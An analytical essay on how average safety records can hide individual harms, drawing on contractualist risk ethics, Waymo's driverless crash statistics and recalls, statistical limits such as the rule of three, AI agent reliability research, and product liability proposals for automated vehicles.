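This theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be hurt. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) uses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die.

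Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges the choice *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand. Suppose perfect health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth zero. The first vaccine leaves every child with a paralysed leg, so its value for each child is 8. The second gives each child a 0.999 chance of perfect health and otherwise results in death, so its expected value for each child is 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. The doctors should therefore choose the second. They can truthfully tell the parents of a child who died that they did what was best for that child when they had to decide. Someone who judges *ex post*, by the losses people end up with, would choose the first, because the second will almost certainly result in some child's death, which is a worse loss than a paralysed leg.

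Rüger objects that Frick's view depends too heavily on ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether the villain shoots Zeta, whose box is too weak to stop a bullet, or shoots at the other 25, who will survive with injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist saves Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is 10 × 25/26, or 9.62, if the villain shoots at the weak box, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view now lets the person in the weak box die, although the only change is that nobody knows who that person is.

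Anyone who defends a system's failures by pointing to everyone's prospects faces the same problem, since the defence becomes easier the less the system's maker knows about who will be hurt. Frick offers a partial answer. He thinks people can rely on their ignorance only if finding out more would have been unreasonably burdensome. A company that could easily have found out whom its product endangers, but chose not to, would lose the excuse.

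Judging by actual losses, by contrast, seems to forbid too much. Air travel will almost certainly injure somebody on the ground eventually, and that person's loss is worse than any passenger's loss of a convenient journey. Barbara Fried argued in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that ordinary life is full of such risks, so contractualists must either rule out nearly everything or let small benefits to many people outweigh serious risks to a few. Aaron James wrote in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) that judging by actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by expected outcomes makes contractualism hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis.

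Endörfer thinks compensation can help defend the ex post view. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a falling piece of aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. The airlines could give everyone 50 cents in advance or give each injured person $500,000. Either plan costs about $5 million and has an expected value of 50 cents per person. Someone who judges only by prospects therefore has no reason to prefer the second plan, and should prefer the first if the advance payment rises to a dollar. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already been paid.

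One reply to Endörfer is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. He answers that a large enough advance would change their minds, and gives $10,000 as an example. He adds that contractualists cannot object to the total cost, only to each payer's share. But if it took $10,000 each, the advances would total $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers, compared with five cents each for compensating the injured. The passengers could reasonably reject that, so the ex ante view may lead to the right plan more often than Endörfer allows. His objection still holds whenever a small advance would be enough.

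We can apply the two views to the new system from the start of this report, which cuts its users' risk of injury from 100 to 20 in a million. Suppose it also raises the risk to some pedestrians from 5 to 15 in a million, that every injury costs $500,000, and that a user and a pedestrian are both hurt.

| | User | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Change in risk | 80 in a million lower | 10 in a million higher |
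| Value of that change beforehand | $40 gain | $5 loss |
| Can the maker say it acted in her interest? | Yes | No |
| Payment that answers an ex ante complaint about the change | None | $5 in advance |
| Payment that answers an ex post complaint | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The maker can give the user Frick's justification, that the system was the better choice for her when she faced the risk. It can tell the pedestrian only that the system added less risk for her than it removed for each user. That may be enough to justify deploying the system, but the pedestrian can fairly ask why she should face more risk for someone else's benefit.

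An ex post contractualist could also allow the system if it reduces total injuries. Endörfer accepts that numbers can break a tie between harms of similar weight, which is why ambulances may run red lights if they save more lives than they take. But he would not leave an injured person uncompensated when others could pay at little cost to themselves. Jeb gained nothing from air travel, but the same reasoning covers the user, because a $500,000 loss is far heavier than a small charge on each person who uses the system.

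The decision to deploy a system should therefore be based on people's prospects, while compensation for those it has hurt should be based on their actual losses. The philosopher Suikkanen has proposed a version of contractualism that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. Payment cannot undo a death, so Endörfer accepts that some activities may have to stop, unless stopping them would cause more harm of the same kind.

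### Five separate losses

Even when a group's average payment is correct, a member of the group may lack any of these:

- An explanation of what happened to her. A company can pay in full and keep its investigation private.
- A finding of fault. A settlement can pay her and explain the accident without deciding whether anyone wronged her.
- Payment in proportion to her own loss. A court can find the company at fault and still award her the group's average.
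- A voice. An official can calculate her loss exactly from records without ever giving her the chance to add something that the records leave out.
- Correction of the cause. A company can compensate her and go on selling the same product.

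## What can a good average hide?

A good average can make individual failures easy to overlook, even when nobody is trying to conceal them, and a company can't correct the cause of a failure that nobody notices. Waymo's driverless taxis are a useful test case because few AI systems in public use have a safety record as long or as favourable.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this amounts to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers. All these counts include crashes that someone else caused.

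The reduction is much larger for some types of crash than for others:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for about a sixth of the benchmark but nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo only 40 percent less often. So most of the 88 probably involved another driver hitting a Waymo from behind. Someone would have to look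 at each crash to find out whether the Waymo had braked in a way that the driver behind could not have expected.

### Two studies of the same cars

Waymo corrects its benchmark for the many crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Teoh and his colleagues instead removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported. Federal rules had required companies to report even trivial contact, and 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 described 977 separate incidents. The researchers set aside about a quarter of these, including scrapes in car parks. They read the accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

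Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower overall. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin.

The Austin figure means very little because it rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. One fewer crash would have made Waymo look 48 percent safer than human drivers, and one more would have made it look 55 percent more dangerous.

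San Francisco is harder to explain. It has the smallest reduction of the three larger cities in the institute's figures but the largest of any city in Waymo's, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The figures differ partly because the institute's 35 percent covers every crash worth reporting to the police, including those that only damaged vehicles. For injury crashes alone, the institute's data show a reduction of about 76 percent in San Francisco and 81 percent overall, close to Waymo's overall figure of 82 percent. The periods also differ, with more than four fifths of Waymo's miles coming after the institute's data end.

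The benchmarks differ most of all. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so the police see only 68 percent of them. Multiplying its benchmarks by 0.68 removes that correction and allows a rough comparison with the institute's figures for human drivers, in injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Correction removed | Institute's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
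| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The correction accounts for nearly the whole gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the institute's. Geography probably explains the remaining difference. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and crashes are more frequent in dense districts. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco.

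Waymo's weighting comes closer to showing how human drivers would have done on the same streets, but its correction uses a national estimate that may not fit every city. The cars are safer than human drivers by either benchmark, though the size of the difference varies. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 47 percent below even the institute's much lower benchmark of 1.27.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from how they drive. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample, 31 had nobody inside. About 81 percent of the crashes involving empty cars caused damage but no injuries, compared with 55 percent for occupied ones. Having fewer people in cars to injure is a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse it.

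A fleet can also look safe because its cars are new. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles with a death rate 10 percent below average. The whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver makes these vehicles more dangerous, but the braking more than makes up for it. They call this a *risk subsidy*. Such a subsidy seems to explain little of Waymo's record. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

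Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so neither source has a separate rate for them. But careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82 percent below the average to match Waymo's.

Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's major competitors. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the researchers' criteria. If its cars had driven 10 million miles, their crash rate would have been about the same as that of human drivers. At 2 million miles it would have been five times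 as high, and at 40 million a quarter as high.

### Groups that do worse

Suppose a new system cuts the risk of injury from 10 to 2 in a million for 95 percent of people and raises it from 10 to 30 in a million for the other 5 percent. The average risk is then

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 in a million

which is 66 percent lower than before. The unlucky 5 percent now face three times their old risk and suffer 44 percent of all the remaining injuries. A *risk transfer* is a change like this, which lowers total harm but raises the risk of an identifiable group.

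Koopman and Widen give an extreme example in which a technology halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt the public would accept it. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report that recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls.

Waymo's figures show large improvements for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which rules out the most obvious risk transfers but not smaller ones. Suppose 5 percent of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers, or about five, would involve people in wheelchairs. If all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had involved wheelchair users, the group's risk would have risen by half, and the table would still show a 93 percent reduction for pedestrians. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and an investigator can check because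 there are only seven crashes.

When an average is broken into groups, the figures for small groups are unreliable. In the institute's study, Waymo's cars had a 19 percent higher rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers did. But that figure came from three crashes, and the data were compatible with anything from a 62 percent reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's later and larger dataset shows 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Anyone who examines enough small groups will find some that look alarming by chance and will miss others that are in real danger.

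Investigating a single event can raise questions that no breakdown of the statistics would. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) records that it was drop-off time, that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, so the event would count as one injury crash among about 180. An investigator can ask whether the car should have been driving more slowly outside a school at that hour.

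### Failures too rare to see

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, independently of every other use. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the *p* that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

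(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 tests, the statistical *rule of three* lets us be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3 in 1,000. With a million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 dangerous answers.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate of 0.022. At the human rate, about one fatal crash would be expected over that distance, and there would be none about a third of the time. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, on this evidence alone, that its cars were less deadly than human drivers.

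Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable comparison. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, so a useful comparison may soon be possible.

For a small group, the bound is much looser. If 50 of the chatbot's 1,000 tests concerned teenagers, finding no failures puts the overall failure rate below 0.3 percent but the rate for teenagers only below about 6 percent. A developer could truthfully report no failures both overall and for teenagers.

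Software updates add to the problem, because one version's safety record may not apply to the next. Waymo combines all its releases because, it says, splitting up the miles would leave too few for a meaningful comparison. That is a sound reason, but combining releases makes a bad one hard to spot. If one release had doubled the injury-crash rate over 10 million miles, Waymo's overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69.

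### One fault in every car

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which is a poor assumption when every car runs the same software.

In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classed the car as an obstruction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. All 3,067 cars had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks but no collisions, so the fault added nothing to the injury rate.

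A single update can also fix a fault that every car shares. Waymo updated all its cars in less than two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,067 human drivers that quickly. But the incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining several in Austin, including two in January 2026. One involved a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, and notes that opening a query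 is not a finding that the remedy failed.

Waymo has also recalled its fleet for other software faults. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 cars that could drive into standing water, according to NHTSA (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 that could enter closed freeway construction zones, according to a separate NHTSA letter (2026). It issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, after California had barred its cars from freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these freeway events, and its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so someone who followed only the injury rate would have had no warning of the problem.

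A shared cause can make a clean record almost worthless. Imagine two fleets of 3,000 cars that each receive a software update every month. In one fleet, every car has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous failure each month. In the other, one update in 1,000 makes every car fail. Both fleets average three failures a month. Over ten years, the fleet with independent failures will have about 360. The fleet with the shared cause has an 89 percent chance of having none.

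An analyst who counted 360,000 clean car-months would apply the rule of three and conclude that the risk was below 1 in 120,000 per car per month. It is actually 1 in 1,000. The mistake is treating each car as a separate trial, when each update is a trial and there have been only 120. With 120 trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 2.5 percent on the chance that the next update is disastrous.

Koopman and Widen mention shared causes other than faulty updates, including overloaded mobile networks and power cuts that disable traffic lights, either of which could affect hundreds of cars at once. They warn that such events could make any forecast inaccurate if it assumes random, independent failures.

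### The same people each time

Shared software can also fail one person repeatedly. Suppose five employers use AI to screen job applicants, and each employer's system wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the five systems make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 10. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find a 10 percent error rate in both cases. Real systems would probably fall in between, since different companies may train their models on similar data.

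The same distinction applies to one system that a person uses many times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI agent that always fails on certain tasks gets the same accuracy score as one that fails equally often but at random. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking.) The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service.

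Their measure of *outcome consistency* starts with the share of attempts at a task that succeed, *p*. The task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always completes 60 percent of its tasks and always fails the rest. Its accuracy is 60 percent and its consistency is 1. Another has a 60 percent chance on every task, so its accuracy is the same but its true consistency is only 0.04. Given five attempts at a task, the erratic agent has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8 percent chance of succeeding every time.

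Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt with identical instructions. Overall reliability also covers how well an agent copes with disruptions and whether it can tell when it has failed. It improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

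Consistency helps a company predict what its agent will do, but it can be bad for the people the agent fails. A customer with an unusual booking can retry an erratic agent and will probably succeed within two or three attempts. A consistent agent that can't handle her booking will fail every time. A high consistency score therefore makes it more important to find out which cases the agent gets wrong and whom they affect.

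Some of these failures may come from how people phrase their requests. When the researchers had another AI model reword instructions without changing their meaning, some models did noticeably worse. Because real customers didn't write the rewordings, the experiment doesn't show which customers would be affected. But someone who usually phrases requests in a way an agent handles badly could be at a disadvantage each time, and the average success rate would barely change if few people wrote as she did.

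### Keeping safety out of the score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that the worst harm comes from rare events. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still get a high average. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate failure that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

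Their separate safety score is itself an average, however:

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of a violation

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. Suppose one agent commits a serious violation in 1 percent of tasks, perhaps by exposing customers' private data, and another commits a minor one in 4 percent. Both agents score 0.99, because the formula counts one serious violation the same as four minor ones, however bad the serious one is. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, which would show the difference.

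On the airline tasks, recent models committed far fewer violations, and serious ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. But 26 tasks with five attempts each make only 130 trials. Even if an agent committed no serious violations in any of them, the rule of three would give a 95 percent upper bound of about 2.3 percent on its true rate. Repeated attempts at the same task are also likely to have similar results, so the real uncertainty is greater.

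In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. The benchmarks typically report a single figure with no margin of error and rarely measure whether a system does more harm to vulnerable groups.

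Yu and colleagues propose making test results more realistic by taking account of how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 percent of harmful test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, requests about self-harm made up 0.05 percent of the total and hateful or toxic ones 0.14 percent. Multiplying these shares by the model's failure rates gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 conversations and one unrefused hateful or toxic request in every 15,000. These figures estimate how often failures occur in practice better than the refusal rates alone. But a developer who used them to decide what to fix would rank self-harm below hate because fewer people ask about it, even though a single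 bad answer about self-harm could contribute to someone's death.

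## Should a fleet's record decide who answers for one crash?

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed in 2017 that courts use a driverless fleet's overall record to settle many of the lawsuits over its crashes. Unlike human drivers, who each make their own mistakes, the cars in a fleet are all driven by the same operating system. Geistfeld reasoned that someone who sues over how one car handled a junction is therefore objecting to the design of all of them. He concluded that courts should judge that design by the whole fleet's performance, whatever the circumstances of the crash.

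He also proposed that a maker meets its duty to design a reasonably safe system if tests before the cars go on sale show that a fully functioning fleet drives at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles. Suppose conventional vehicles would injure 100 people over some distance and the new fleet would injure 45. The maker would have met its duty, so none of the 45 could win by arguing that the software should have driven better.

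Crash victims could still sue on other grounds, which Pankey (2023) lists in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, a survey of Geistfeld's approach. The maker would be liable without any proof of carelessness if hardware failed or a programming error made the system malfunction, and usually if a hacker caused the crash. It would also be liable if it gave inadequate warnings or designed the car to protect its customers at the expense of bystanders.

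The warning would have to disclose that even a fully functioning system will sometimes crash. Geistfeld wanted it to include the car's yearly insurance premium, because insurers could set one premium for a whole fleet and buyers could use that premium as a safety rating. This is a sensible way to inform buyers, but pedestrians don't see the warning and haven't agreed to the risk.

Geistfeld aimed to stop legal uncertainty from delaying a technology that he expected to save many lives. Most American states judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative, but some judge it by what an ordinary consumer would expect. A maker selling cars nationwide can't easily tell how much testing would satisfy both standards. Geistfeld wanted NHTSA to resolve this with national rules on testing and warnings. Pankey liked the plan but doubted that the agency would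 adopt anything so sweeping soon.

### Why one crash can mislead a jury

Geistfeld's reasoning is most persuasive when a design choice helps some people and hurts others. Suppose a maker can set its cars to brake at fainter signs of pedestrians. The cautious setting would prevent three pedestrian injuries a year but cause ten other injuries, because the cars would sometimes brake for shadows and the drivers behind would hit them. The maker chooses the less cautious setting. An injured pedestrian can truthfully tell a jury that the other setting would have saved her.

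If juries look only at the crash in front of them, the plaintiff will probably win. If the maker had chosen the cautious setting, it might have paid for few of the ten extra injuries, because the driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash. Judging each crash separately could therefore reward makers for choosing the design that hurts more people.

But the figures that justify the maker's choice are the three and the ten. The fleet might be twice as safe as human drivers with either setting, so its overall record doesn't show which setting was better. A jury needs data on the choice that led to the crash, which is close to what the usual test for a defective design already requires.

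Geistfeld's threshold, twice as safe as human drivers, would also be hard to prove for fatal crashes. The human rate is 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so a fleet's rate would have to be 0.011 or lower. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles (3/0.011) without a fatal crash to show this with 95 percent confidence. Waymo's cars had driven roughly that far by June 2026, years after they began carrying passengers. A test before sale would have to rely on less serious crashes, and the maker would soon update the tested software. Geistfeld did want compulsory updates after sale, so that a fleet could learn from situations its testers had missed.

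A harder problem is deciding when a system is "fully functioning". If a programmer types the wrong number and a car speeds up at a red light, that is plainly an error. But much of a modern driving system consists of models trained on examples, and if such a model misjudges a stopped bus, there may be no faulty line of code. An injured person's lawyer would call this a programming error, for which the maker always pays, while the maker would call it one of the failures its fleet record already covers. If the parties had to fight over that distinction in every lawsuit, Geistfeld's rule would settle far fewer lawsuits than it seems to.

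### What a good record can leave out

Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but insufficient, so they would reject Geistfeld's threshold as a complete test of safe design. They would also check whether the cars shift risk onto a vulnerable group, drive negligently, or crash in a pattern that the maker could fix.

Their example of a technology that halves road deaths but kills only children at school buses would just meet Geistfeld's threshold. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* contains a later, starker version, presented as hypothetical. Driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects the public to remember the 10,000 children and not the 30,000 lives saved.

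The example damages Geistfeld's position less than it appears to. He could call running red lights a programming error, and the parents could argue that the maker had protected bystanders less well than passengers. A more realistic fleet would break no traffic rule but be slightly worse than human drivers at recognising road workers. Nobody would have chosen to endanger the workers, so it is unclear whether a duty to treat bystanders equally would help them. Koopman and Widen would object to the added risk whether or not anyone intended it.

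However, refusing every shift of risk from one group to another could lead to many more deaths. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that the public would accept a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Banning that vehicle would result in 900 more deaths overall. A better response might be to allow it but require its maker to pay the pedestrians' families and reduce the added risk. Koopman and Widen admit that their own limits on shifting risk may reduce the technology's benefits.

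Koopman and Widen's position on negligence is stronger. They imagine police arresting a man whose car ran a red light and killed a pedestrian while he slept in a reclining seat, as the manufacturer had invited him to do. They think the law should hold the software to the standard of a human driver and make the manufacturer answer for it. A good safety record would be no excuse, since someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

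This approach would also make ordinary cases cheaper. A pedestrian suing over a defective design may need experts to explain the software and propose a better version. If she can sue for negligent driving, she may only have to prove that the car ran a red light, because courts generally treat an unexcused traffic violation as negligence. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that a modern vehicle's data logs can supply that proof.

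A driver who is less to blame for a crash may still have been able to avoid it. In one crash that Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding car because it predicted that the car would turn off. When the car kept coming, the robotaxi stopped in its lane. The company said the other driver was more at fault, but a cautious driver would have waited. Koopman and Widen therefore want makers' vehicles to do better than human drivers on all crashes, as well as on the crashes the vehicles cause.

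The third check, for fixable patterns, is close to what American regulators already do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that NHTSA treats a safety defect as a specific problem it can link to a pattern of incidents, and that the agency has not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer overall. One recall, for example, concerned software that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

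Suppose a fleet that is already twice as safe as human drivers has a fault that will injure five more people, at a cost of $500,000 each. If a $300,000 update would prevent those injuries, the maker should install it, and the fleet's overall record is no good reason to wait. But looking only for patterns of failure can miss a fleet that is dangerous overall. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, yet there might be no particular defect to recall.

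### Does liability delay safer cars?

The main argument for protecting makers from lawsuits is that people also die when safer cars are delayed. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves, which helped popularise the idea that self-driving cars should go on the road once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, without waiting until they are nearly perfect. With about 40,000 road deaths a year, a 10 percent improvement across all driving would save about 4,000 people a year.

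Ordinary liability should favour a safer fleet. Suppose human drivers cause four injury crashes per million miles, a fleet causes one, and each crash costs $100,000. If courts apply the same standard to both, liability costs 40 cents a mile for human driving and 10 cents for the fleet. The fleet keeps a 30-cent advantage per mile even though it pays for its crashes.

The delay argument is stronger if courts treat makers more harshly than drivers. In a case discussed below, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, which equals the fleet's charge of 10 cents a mile over about 2.4 billion miles. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, warned in a court brief that imposing legal duties too soon could lock in early designs and penalise the experiments that make cars safer.

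Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of automated driving, describes a scenario in which regulators require a company to explain why its car chose a certain speed before a serious crash. The explanations become informal rules, and lawyers sue whenever a car departs from them. Eventually, companies send their cars only where no crash could embarrass them, such as wide, empty streets after midnight. The essay says things probably would not go that far, but argues that regulators should commit in advance to the principle that a bad outcome does not prove fault.

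The author finds the delay argument a less convincing reason to accept an average standard, because it would justify any car that beats the average human driver, however badly that car behaves around children. A company with a legal duty to pay for negligent crashes can also keep its cars on the road while it compensates people and repairs the software, unless the damages are too large or unpredictable to insure against.

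### The school buses

Waymo's many school bus violations, which led to no reported injuries, are a test of these arguments. The case began with an Atlanta news report about a car that failed to stay stopped for a bus on September 22, 2025, while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. NHTSA opened an investigation based on that one incident (NHTSA, 2025).

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. School Bus Fleet quotes the district's reply that five of the violations had happened after that letter.

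The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed a November 17 update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. That may have been true, but it was a claim about averages. To check it, outsiders would have needed to know how often Waymos and human drivers met stopped buses and how often each drove past. NHTSA has kept even its total count of Waymo incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

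On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB found that six vehicles in total had passed the stopped bus. A company could use the other vehicles to argue that human drivers are no better. But a person's mistake partly caused this violation, so it doesn't fit Geistfeld's picture of a single operating system driving every car. Rewriting the software that had stopped for the bus would not be enough if the worker could still give the wrong answer.

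Waymo's December 2025 recall did not require a lawsuit, and without an injury there were probably no grounds for one. If one of the cars had hit a child, Koopman and Widen's approach would have made the company's liability fairly clear, because the car had broken a traffic law meant to protect children. Under Geistfeld's rule, the family might first have had to prove that the software had malfunctioned. The recall notice would have helped them, but Waymo could have pointed to injury data showing that its cars were far more than twice as safe as human drivers.

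Federal investigators have not determined whether the repair was adequate. The NTSB is investigating another passing on March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In its query of November 2026, which covers 2,895 cars, NHTSA will examine what caused the incidents after the update. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB to finish its final report 12 to 24 months after it opened its investigation in January.

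### The child in Santa Monica

When a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026, the company argued that its car had done better than a human driver would. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that, in Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This comparison is stricter than one with the average driver, who may be tired or looking at a phone. But it measures how quickly a driver reacts once a child appears, and a careful driver might have slowed before then.

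We can estimate how much difference that would have made. With steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. For the Waymo, that amount was at least

17² − 6² = 253

A car starting at √253, or 15.9 miles per hour, would therefore have stopped just before reaching her. If the human driver in Waymo's model also approached at 17, that driver would have needed to slow to √(17² − 14²), or about 9.6 miles per hour, before braking for the child in order to stop in time. These figures are rough because they assume that the child would have been in the same place and ignore that a slower car travels less far before it starts to brake.

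A human driver would have had to drive very slowly past the school to be sure of stopping, while the Waymo might have needed to go only one or two miles per hour slower. The car's quick reactions are Waymo's best defence, but they also mean it could have avoided the child with almost no delay for its passengers.

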